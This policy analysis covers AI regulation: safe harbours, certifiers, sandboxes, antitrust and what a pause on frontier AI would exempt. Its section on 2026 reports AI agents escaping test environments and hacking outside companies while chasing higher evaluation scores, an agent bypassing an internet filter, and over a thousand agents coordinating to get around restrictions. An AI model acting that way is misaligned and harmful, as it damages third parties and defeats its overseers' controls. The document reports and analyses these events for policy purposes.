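A cap could work for a model on the developer's own servers, but it would have to limit the amount of use as well as the number of customers, because one customer can run thousands of copies at once. Even then, a single user might do enormous damage with one cyberattack or biological weapon, so for these harms the identity of the users matters more than their number.

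The updatable authorisations that NHTSA gave Zoox would suit hosted models better. Like a robotaxi company, an AI developer can monitor its systems, change their software and switch them all off. A government could first allow a model for a few kinds of work, then widen the permission as evidence came in.

None of that is possible once weights are public, so they are more like published encryption code. They are worse in one respect, because a very capable model could help carry out harmful activity, while the main fear about encryption was that it would hide such activity. Seeds are an intermediate case because they copy themselves, but only over a growing season, and officials can sometimes find and destroy a crop.

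The FAA learned a great deal from drone waivers because operators repeated similar flights thousands of times. Regulators of hosted AI could learn from vetted users in the same way if developers published what those users asked for and what went wrong. This would not work for open weights, because the first waiver would already allow a full release.

Self-classification is harder to transfer to AI. A company can read the length of an encryption key from the design, and a plant breeder can sequence the DNA, although the hornless cattle show that a breeder may miss something. An AI developer has to test its model to learn what it can do, and tests can miss rare abilities. Self-classification with outside spot checks would be reasonable for models well below the frontier.

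The crop rules also compare a new product with what people could get without it. For AI, that would mean exempting a model that gives attackers no more help than models already available for download. Unlike a cap, this test works for open weights, since releasing an ability that is already available adds little danger. But someone would still have to measure the models' abilities, and a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could move the baseline a long way, as chains of equivalence did with artificial hips.

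Bernstein's argument may help open-weight developers, but it is unclear how much. The appeal judges relied on the fact that programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas, but nobody can read billions of numerical weights that way. The judges' objections to unlimited discretion and missing deadlines would apply more easily to AI, and lawmakers can fix those defects without deciding whether weights are speech.

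## Do safe harbours earned by compliance, and sandboxes, work?

Some rules give a company a legal defence, a presumption that it complied, or lighter enforcement if it follows an approved standard or submits to a body that the regulator has approved. These safe harbours depend on what the company does, whereas encryption exporters and plant breeders escape review because of what their products are. The European Union and Texas have put such safe harbours into AI law. California considered one but dropped it before passing SB 813 in September 2026. US children's privacy law has the longest record of using them, and regulators there checked the approved bodies too little. Regulatory sandboxes, which relax some rules during a supervised trial, seem to have helped British financial start-ups raise money, but there is little evidence on whether they protect customers.

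### One injury, three kinds of protection

Suppose a company sells an AI model that helps clinics calculate drug doses. A private body certified the model in January. In March the company's logs showed that the model sometimes doubled the dose for patients with weak kidneys, but the company did nothing. In June a patient received a double dose and suffered $400,000 of harm. She sues for negligence, so she must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care.

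If the law gives certified companies immunity, the court dismisses her claim at the start. Her lawyers never get to demand the logs, so nobody outside the company learns about the warning in March.

An affirmative defence is one that the company has to raise and prove. If it proved that the model had a valid certificate in June, it would win even if the patient showed that the company had ignored the logs. Her best chance is to attack the certificate, for example by showing that it covered only the January version of the model and that the company updated the model in April.

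Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that the company took reasonable care until the patient produces evidence that it didn't. The logs are such evidence, so the case continues and a jury decides.

Most compliance-based safe harbours in AI law only limit what a regulator can do, so they give the company none of these protections against the patient.

### What Europe and Texas offer

The EU's AI Act gives its strongest reward to developers that follow a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Those developers get a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements the standard covers. The standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline, so developers of general-purpose models have had to rely instead on the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025.

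The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing the code gives a developer a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but it does not create a presumption of conformity. The Commission has said it will focus on checking whether signatories keep their commitments, and the Act requires it to take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. Signatories to the safety chapter also promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators who follow certain rules.

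OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, arguing that the code went further than the Act. Meta has the same legal duties as the others but must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. A large company can do that, but a start-up would find it harder to design and defend its own method, so a ready-made one is more useful to it.

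Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, mostly bans intentional misuse, such as building a system meant to encourage suicide. A company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through feedback, through testing (including red teaming) or by following a state agency's guidelines. Discovery through an internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with NIST's risk management framework for generative AI or another recognised framework. On a literal reading, complying with a framework protects a company only if its internal review also found the violation, though summaries of the law often present compliance as a complete defence.

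This is a sensible incentive, because a company may otherwise avoid testing for fear of creating evidence against itself. It also costs a small company little, since no certificate is needed. But the defence is poorly suited to these bans, because a company that deliberately built a harmful system already knows it is harmful without red-teaming it. Only the state attorney general can enforce the Act, and he must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. The injured patient could still sue under ordinary negligence law.

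### How California dropped the liability shield

The first draft of SB 813, from Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let California's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. A certificate in force at the time of an injury would have been an affirmative defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

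The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, called this defence "near total immunity". It would also have protected businesses that used a certified product. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The family could not sue the company or the developer. The committee added that businesses would have had a reason not to look for dangers, because knowing about them could make any harm look intentional.

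In April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that would apply only to developers. A plaintiff could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The patient in the dosing case already needs such evidence to prove negligence, so the presumption would have changed little, although a certificate might have impressed a jury.

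By January 2026 the presumption was gone too. The provisions listed in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) include no liability clause, although the document's cost estimate still describes one. The law Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), provides only that an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

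SB 813 therefore dropped the liability protection in its early drafts. Trial lawyers had pointed out in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company followed good safety standards, so the final clause gives developers little they didn't already have. The clause can even help plaintiffs. If an audit had found the dosing error and the company had ignored the finding, the patient could use the audit against the company.

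A voluntary scheme for recognising good auditors remains. By January 2028 a state agency must publish criteria for "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, but developers don't have to hire one.

A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the wider audit market. It requires California to open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. An academic who tests a chatbot for her own paper probably does not need to register, because she isn't auditing a company's controls. A freelancer who sells compliance audits must register, pay a yearly fee and follow the law's rules on reports and independence. Licensed accountants count as meeting many of those rules if they follow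 their own professional standards, which gives accounting firms an advantage over small security firms.

Developers who have no duty to be audited and get no legal reward for it have only commercial reasons to pay for an audit, such as winning customers' trust. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) that no California bill requiring independent AI audits had become law, despite several attempts. Demand for audits may come first from Illinois, which will require large frontier developers to pay for one each year.

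### Antitrust protection in return for open weights

Developers who want to cooperate on safety risk breaking US antitrust law, which can prohibit rivals from agreeing to withhold a product or refuse a customer. A private plaintiff who wins can collect three times its losses. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* reports that the leading laboratories are asking Congress for an antitrust safe harbour so they can work together against security threats, including distillation.

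Congress has made similar allowances before. A 2015 law let companies share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law, though it did not let them fix prices or divide markets. Under a 1984 law, companies that notify the government of a joint research venture pay only the plaintiff's actual losses, instead of triple that amount, if they lose an antitrust case over it.

The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, wants to limit the new protection to laboratories that release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once the models have passed independent risk evaluations. Its main concern is Chinese competition. Chinese models accounted for 41% of open-weight downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. The institute argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases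 are too irregular to plan around.

Regular releases would benefit start-ups and universities, but the condition does not address the harm that antitrust law exists to prevent. If two laboratories shared a list of customers they suspected of distillation and wrongly included a start-up, it would lose both suppliers at once, and an open-weight model released months later would be at best a partial replacement. Limiting the safe harbour to safety information and giving blocked customers a quick appeal would address that risk more directly.

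The schedule could also put pressure on the evaluators, because a developer might lose its antitrust protection if they failed its model. The institute accepts that the releases would have to be strong enough to beat Chinese models yet safe enough to publish, and that this range may be narrow. It cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that the best open Chinese models are only four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks.

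### Two decades of children's privacy programmes

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) generally requires websites and apps to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13. If a company joins an industry programme that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has approved, and fully follows the programme's rules, the FTC treats it as complying with the law for enforcement purposes (Millar and Marshall, 2021).

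To win FTC approval, a programme must protect children at least as well as the federal rule does, assess its members independently, and give them effective incentives to comply. The FTC says it must decide on an application within 180 days, after taking public comments. Children can be left unprotected if either the FTC's checks on the programme or the programme's checks on its member companies fail.

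The FTC has rarely acted against an approved programme. In 2012 it approved one run by Aristotle, a political data company. In early 2021 the FTC warned Aristotle that it might not have monitored its members closely enough. Aristotle withdrew on 1 June, and the FTC took it off the approved list on 4 August. Bloomberg Law's *Aristotle Loses FTC Approval for Children's Privacy Compliance* (2021) reports that Aristotle's programme was the first to lose approval in two decades of enforcement.

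Aristotle denied any failure. In MLex's *Aristotle International says it respected COPPA privacy rules* (2021), it said it had left for business reasons, as it had only two remaining clients. No court or hearing tested either account. The FTC removed a body that had already resigned and had very little business to lose, so the episode is weak evidence that the threat of removal keeps certifiers honest. The companies that had paid Aristotle also lost their favourable treatment.

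TRUSTe, a much larger certifier, kept its approval despite more serious trouble. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it had promised on websites with its privacy seals, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. In 2017 it paid New York State another $100,000 over inadequate checks for tracking software on children's sites.

The best evidence on outcomes comes from *"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"* (2018), in which Irwin Reyes and colleagues ran 5,855 children's Android apps and recorded what data each one sent. Most appeared to violate COPPA. The researchers found no clear sign that certification had raised standards, and some of their data suggested that certified apps did worse. The apps that sought certification may have been more complex than average, so this doesn't prove that certification made them worse. It does suggest that the safe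 harbour gave companies legal protection without much of the compliance that was supposed to earn it.

The FTC's *COPPA Final Rule* (2025) tightened the scheme. It requires programmes to publish lists of their members and certified services, update them every six months, and report every three years on their technical ability to assess members. Public lists let people check whether a company that claims to be a member is one. In 2020 the FTC accused the games company Miniclip of claiming for years to belong to a programme that had ended its membership in 2015.

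### Shopping for an easy certifier

A company that can choose its certifier has a reason to pick a lenient one, and certifiers have a reason to be lenient. California's Judiciary Committee therefore warned of a "race to the bottom". It also noted that SB 813's sponsor, the non-profit Fathom, considered itself one of the few organisations qualified to become a certifier.

Some evidence suggests that lenient certifiers attract untrustworthy customers. In a 2011 study of online privacy seals, the economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. He judged the sites by a security company's ratings, and the result held when he looked only at complex commercial sites.

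*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year it also paid auditors more for accuracy. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

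The regulator made these changes together, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. Pollution is also easier to check than AI risk, because a second engineer can measure the same chimney, while two competent teams may reach different conclusions about the same model. Still, the experiment provides much stronger evidence than exists for most remedies.

California's two laws adopt only part of this remedy. Auditors may not accept fees that depend on the result, audit their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft of AB 1405 would also have barred them from taking such a job for a year after the audit. The company still chooses and pays its auditor, which creates the incentive that the Gujarat reform removed. Anthropic has suggested pooled funding for evaluators. Assigning evaluators at random would be harder because few are qualified.

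### What sandboxes relax

A safe harbour earned by compliance requires a company to meet an existing standard, whereas a regulatory sandbox is useful when regulators do not yet know what the standard should be.

| Scheme | What the company gains | How long | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Guidance, and no fines under the Act if it follows the agreed plan and guidance in good faith | Set in each plan | It stays liable for damage to others |
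| Utah, since 2024 | Reduced fines, or time to fix a problem before a fine | 12 months, extendable by 12 | Terms agreed with the state case by case |
| Texas, since 2026 | Relief from some state licensing and other rules | Up to 36 months | No relief from the AI law's core bans |
| Federal SANDBOX Act (proposed) | Waivers from federal agencies' rules | Two years, renewable up to ten in all | Must report harmful incidents |

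The EU gives small companies priority in its sandboxes and normally charges them nothing. A company that completes the trial receives a report that can speed up the later assessment of a high-risk system. The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would favour applicants more strongly. If an agency did not respond within about 90 days to a request to waive its rules, the White House science office could presume that the agency did not object. A safety rule might then be waived without an overworked agency ever considering the request.

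In January 2026 Utah announced that a company called Doctronic could use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor's approval each time. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system could work alone. This review limits the harm from an early mistake and produces evidence about the system's accuracy, though a sample of 250 could still miss a rare error.

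### What Britain's financial sandbox achieved

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the best-known sandbox in 2016. The FCA gave start-ups advice and a restricted authorisation to test financial products on a limited number of real customers. Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr and colleagues (2024) studied the results in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*.

Researchers compared how much capital companies raised before and after entering the sandbox with the amounts raised by similar companies that never entered. Companies in the sandbox raised about 15% more, and their probability of raising any capital in a given period rose by 50%, for example from 10% to about 15%. They were also more likely to survive and to patent inventions. The funding gain was greater for small and young companies, about which investors know least, so the regulator's scrutiny may have reassured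 investors.

The obvious problem is selection. The FCA accepted only 50 of the 146 applications in the first year, and it looked for new ideas that would benefit consumers and were ready to test. Investors like companies with such ideas anyway. Because the FCA admitted companies in batches, the economists could also compare early entrants with later ones that had passed the same selection. This comparison gave similar results, which makes selection by the regulator a less likely explanation. But companies may still have applied just when they were about to launch and look for money.

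Some of the gain may also have come at the expense of other start-ups, if investors moved their money to companies the FCA had picked. The study measured funding, survival and patents but not customers' losses, so it cannot show whether the lighter rules were safe.

The British result may not carry over to AI. A financial company usually cannot trade in Britain without authorisation, so the sandbox offered something start-ups badly needed. Most AI developers can already release a product without anyone's permission, so a sandbox offers them little. Sandboxes are more useful where a strict rule blocks the product, as prescribing rules did in Utah.

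## What would a pause on frontier AI have to exempt?

A pause would stop developers from training or releasing more capable AI models until regulators judged it safe to continue. No government has ordered a general pause, but there are several proposals. OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their own work in 2026. Most proposals would let people keep using existing models and train small ones. It is harder to decide whether to exempt safety research that needs a more capable model, or a company's own use of a model it has not released.

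### What the proposals would let continue

The best-known proposal is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute in March 2023. It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, for at least six months, but no leading developer paused. Developers would have used the time to make existing systems safer and agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit. The pause would have covered so few projects that it hardly needed a research exemption, but the letter did not explain how to measure "more powerful".

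U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders cites the letter in his *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safety legislation. The bill would leave every existing chip in use, but academics and small companies would have to compete with the largest laboratories for a limited supply.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a 20-year ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. Developers would need licences for powerful models, and nobody could use AI to build better AI. Countries would pool their most advanced research in one international laboratory, so a scientist who needed a very capable model would probably have to work with that laboratory.

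The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and smaller ones would not. People could keep using existing models on monitored chips, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

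Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of AI companies support the bill but that it is unlikely to pass.

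| | 2023 open letter | *A Narrow Path* | MIRI's draft treaty | Sanders-Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Encouraged on existing models | Most advanced work in one international laboratory | Allowed unless it also advances general capability | No exemption in the sponsors' summary |
| Evaluation | Encouraged, with outside audits | Part of licensing | Can be exempted from the compute limits | Federal department reviews models |
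| Existing models | Keep running | Keep running within the plan's limits | Keep running on monitored chips | Keep running unless they have banned abilities |
| Small-scale academic training | Allowed | Allowed below the licensing thresholds | No approval below 10^22 FLOP, but some research topics banned | Allowed if it does not count as advanced AI |
| Internal use | Not restricted | No use of AI to improve AI | Allowed on monitored chips | Covered, because the bill restricts development as well as release |

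Two other statements from 2026 do not specify any work that must stop. In "Pacing the Frontier", signed in July, over 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The tools are for slowing development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, proposes three steps: outside evaluators based inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own.

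### How the limits would affect researchers

MIRI's limits would affect some safety experiments. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models from scratch on data that excluded text about biological hazards. Each full-size model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that takes about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, just over the threshold for requiring approval.

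The draft treaty would have required the team to submit all its code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. The team could have used only techniques on an approved list. Data selection counts as a technique, so the coalition would have had to approve any new way of filtering data before anyone could test it at that scale.

Much university work would need no approval. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, take about a week to perform 10^22 operations in a fast, low-precision mode. Renting them for that week at $2.50 per chip per hour costs roughly $7,000. A red team that fine-tunes an open-weight model to remove its safeguards normally needs much less computation. The coalition's technical body could also exempt activities such as safety evaluations and medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP, but the United States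 or China could veto the exemption.

The draft's controls on research could affect academics more than its compute limits would. It restricts work that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, however little computing the work needs. Countries would have to stop their researchers from publishing or teaching prohibited research. A doctoral student could therefore break the rules by working out a promising new training algorithm on paper. Research on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis, would still be allowed if it did not advance general abilities.

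The Sanders-Casar bill creates a different problem because it bans abilities. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, counted a system as superintelligent if it matched people across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. The version they introduced requires a system to exceed people across most domains, according to their press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. This narrower test is less likely to cover existing models.

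But the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive people, according to Roll Call. Safety researchers sometimes train a small model to deceive so that they can test ways of detecting deception, and the ban might make this illegal. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that people with no company affiliation could face up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, so the sponsors clearly expect somebody to work on such models. An explicit exemption for contained experiments would clarify who may do this work.

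### What the companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide what to pause after their systems broke into other organisations' computers. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training.

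On 18 August, OpenAI said it had imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for deployment, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. As described, the pause did not cover other kinds of training. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

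In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks on which a model practises. It did not pause lower-risk environments, and it released two new models the day after the post. Its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, so stopping similar tests made sense. But the halt also temporarily removed one way for outsiders to learn what those models could do.

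OpenAI's September pause was the broadest. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would also pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a finished model, and tool use means letting it browse, run code or operate other software. The quotation is from the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

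If "with tool-use" applies to the whole list, OpenAI could still train and test its top models on tasks that didn't need tools. If it applies only to inference, all training and evaluation of those models had to stop. Either way, OpenAI could work on less capable models during the pause and run its top models without tools.

Both companies decided what to stop based on what a model was doing, whereas MIRI's treaty mainly uses the amount of compute. A company knows what each of its training jobs is for, but an inspector usually doesn't. The companies also stopped some evaluation, which most proposals encourage or exempt. A test of a capable agent can harm outsiders if the agent escapes, so an exemption for evaluation should require secure containment that someone other than the developer has checked.

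These pauses are also evidence about whether companies will stop voluntarily. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or delay work if their models became too capable for their safeguards, and says none of the three has taken meaningful steps to back them up. That is too harsh on OpenAI and Anthropic, which did stop some work. However, the August halts lasted only weeks, followed actual break-ins, and are known mainly from the companies' own accounts. Anthropic had also dropped its promise in February, according to Semafor.

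### How much safety research should a pause allow?

People who want a pause usually want it to give safety research more time, so a pause that stopped this research would defeat its purpose. But if the pause exempts anything called safety research, it may not stop much.

Supporters of a wide exemption argue that some dangers appear only in capable models. In July, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages while working together to get around their restrictions, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Researchers could hardly have studied this in GPT-4. Scher and colleagues themselves expect much harder problems of alignment, or making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, to appear only in advanced systems. One of their suggested conditions for ending the pause is a research field with years of success in solving such problems. If the exemption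 is too narrow for researchers to build that record, the pause might never end.

A capable model might also do some of the safety research itself, which is a focus of one of Anthropic's research teams. On this view, a pause that denies safety researchers the best available model wastes the extra time it gives them.

The best argument for a narrow exemption is that safety research often improves models in other ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop this method, which made ChatGPT useful enough to become a mass product. A company could honestly describe its next flagship model as research into safer AI. Because inspectors can count the operations in a training run but can't observe the company's motives, an exemption based on purpose would lead to an argument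 over every large run.

Scher and colleagues also doubt that AI can automate alignment research safely. Early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones are more dangerous to create. Either way, researchers would have to get useful work out of a system that might not share their goals. They accept that automating the research might work but call it an irresponsible gamble.

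The disagreement is largely about how much researchers can still learn from existing models. If they can learn a great deal, a pause can forbid more capable models with little harm to safety. The break-ins of 2026 support this view, since they showed that current models already misbehave in serious ways that their developers did not prevent. A pause would therefore hinder safety research less today than it would have in 2023. It would hinder research more if researchers ran out of useful experiments on existing models, and nobody knows how soon that would happen.

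A pause could exempt red teaming, small fine-tuning experiments and studies of how existing models work internally, because these usually add little capability. An independent panel could review larger training runs one at a time, as US officials did with virus experiments during the 2014 pause. The panel would need experts who can judge whether a method mainly improves safety, but many of them work for the companies under review.

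### The gap left by internal use

A pause on release alone would let companies keep using their best models themselves. According to thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the July letter, which says leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research".

Suppose a law bans release for six months, and a new model lets its developer's researchers work 50% faster. The developer makes nine months' worth of progress during the ban. Customers, academics and outside testers see none of it until the ban ends, when they face a larger jump in ability than they would have without the ban. Keeping a model inside the company also does not necessarily protect the public, since OpenAI's agents were being tested when they attacked Hugging Face.

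Some American proposals try to close this gap. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a developer's internal use of a model in an emergency, according to Crowell & Moring. The firm also says Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable ones, until federal safeguards are in place. Casar says his bill would immediately stop AI from developing new AI in place of people. Amodei's milder idea, a 60- to 90-day wait before a developer uses a powerful model to build its successor, would at least give evaluators time to work.

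MIRI's draft controls training wherever it happens, so a company gains little by keeping a model private. But the draft lets existing models run, and Scher and colleagues concede that it is much harder to check whether a model is doing dangerous research than whether someone is training a new one. They considered this difficulty manageable because the models available in August 2025 did not seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. If the companies are right about how close they are to automating research, that assumption is already out of date.

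Banning all internal use would go too far, because a developer has to run a model to test and repair it. A rule could allow testing and repair but forbid using the model to build its successor. This would be hard to enforce, because the same coding assistant can write both a safety test and part of a training program. Outside evaluators based in the company, as Amodei proposes, could check records of what the model did, though they would need access to work that companies guard closely.

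### What the Chemical Weapons Convention allows

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows how a near-total ban can still allow scientific work. It treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

The strictest rules cover the chemicals in Schedule 1, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX, which have few or no peaceful uses. A country may make or hold them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons, and may never have more than one tonne in total. It may approve one "single small-scale facility" to make them. It may also approve one other facility for protective work and further sites for research, medicine and pharmaceuticals, each making up to 10 kilograms a year. It must declare all these facilities and open them to international inspection.

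Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year in total for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes is exempt from declaration and routine inspection. The exemption does not cover work on protection against chemical weapons, the nearest equivalent to AI safety research. The convention limits the most sensitive of this defensive work to a few declared facilities.

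Any member can also request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member country, although none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Scher and colleagues copy this power in their draft.

### Which of these limits would work for compute?

| Limit on the most dangerous chemicals | Nearest counterpart for AI | Would it work? |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purposes | Exemption for safety research | Poorly, because one model can serve many purposes |
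| One tonne per country | National cap on training compute | Poorly, because one very large run matters more than many small ones |
| Declared facilities | Declared data centres | Well for large ones, if inspectors can see what the chips are doing |
| One small-scale facility | One approved laboratory for highly capable models | Possibly, if it can prevent theft and escape |
| Under 100 grams a year without declaration | Training below 10^22 FLOP without approval | At first, but the limit would have to keep falling |

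Of the exemptions used in other fields, the one for declared facilities would be the easiest to apply to AI, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced processors in them. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-class chips, but are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Inspectors would also have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted use of existing models. Reliable equipment for doing this remotely may take two to five years to develop, so inspectors would have to work on site at first.

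A single approved laboratory could do the safety research that needs highly capable models, much as *A Narrow Path* suggests. Unlike a nerve agent, which is used up in experiments, stolen model weights can be copied without limit, so the laboratory would have to guard its models for as long as they remained dangerous. Academics would also depend on the laboratory's managers for access, as they now depend on AI companies.

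MIRI's 10^22 FLOP limit is the counterpart to the small-laboratory allowance. Sixteen H100s can reach that limit in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the ban begins, so the draft leaves groups of up to 16 chips unmonitored.

A fixed compute limit becomes less safe over time because the same amount of compute yields more ability every year, whereas 100 grams of sarin is no deadlier than it was in 1997. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, the 10^22 limit would have to drop to about 1.1 × 10^21 after two years to keep the same level of safety, and the largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink from 16 chips to about two. After five years, the limit would have to be 243 times lower. Eventually it would cover ordinary home computers, which the draft is meant to leave unmonitored.

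They therefore propose to stop research that makes training more efficient. Small laboratories could keep their allowance for longer, but only if scientists everywhere stopped developing and publishing better training methods.
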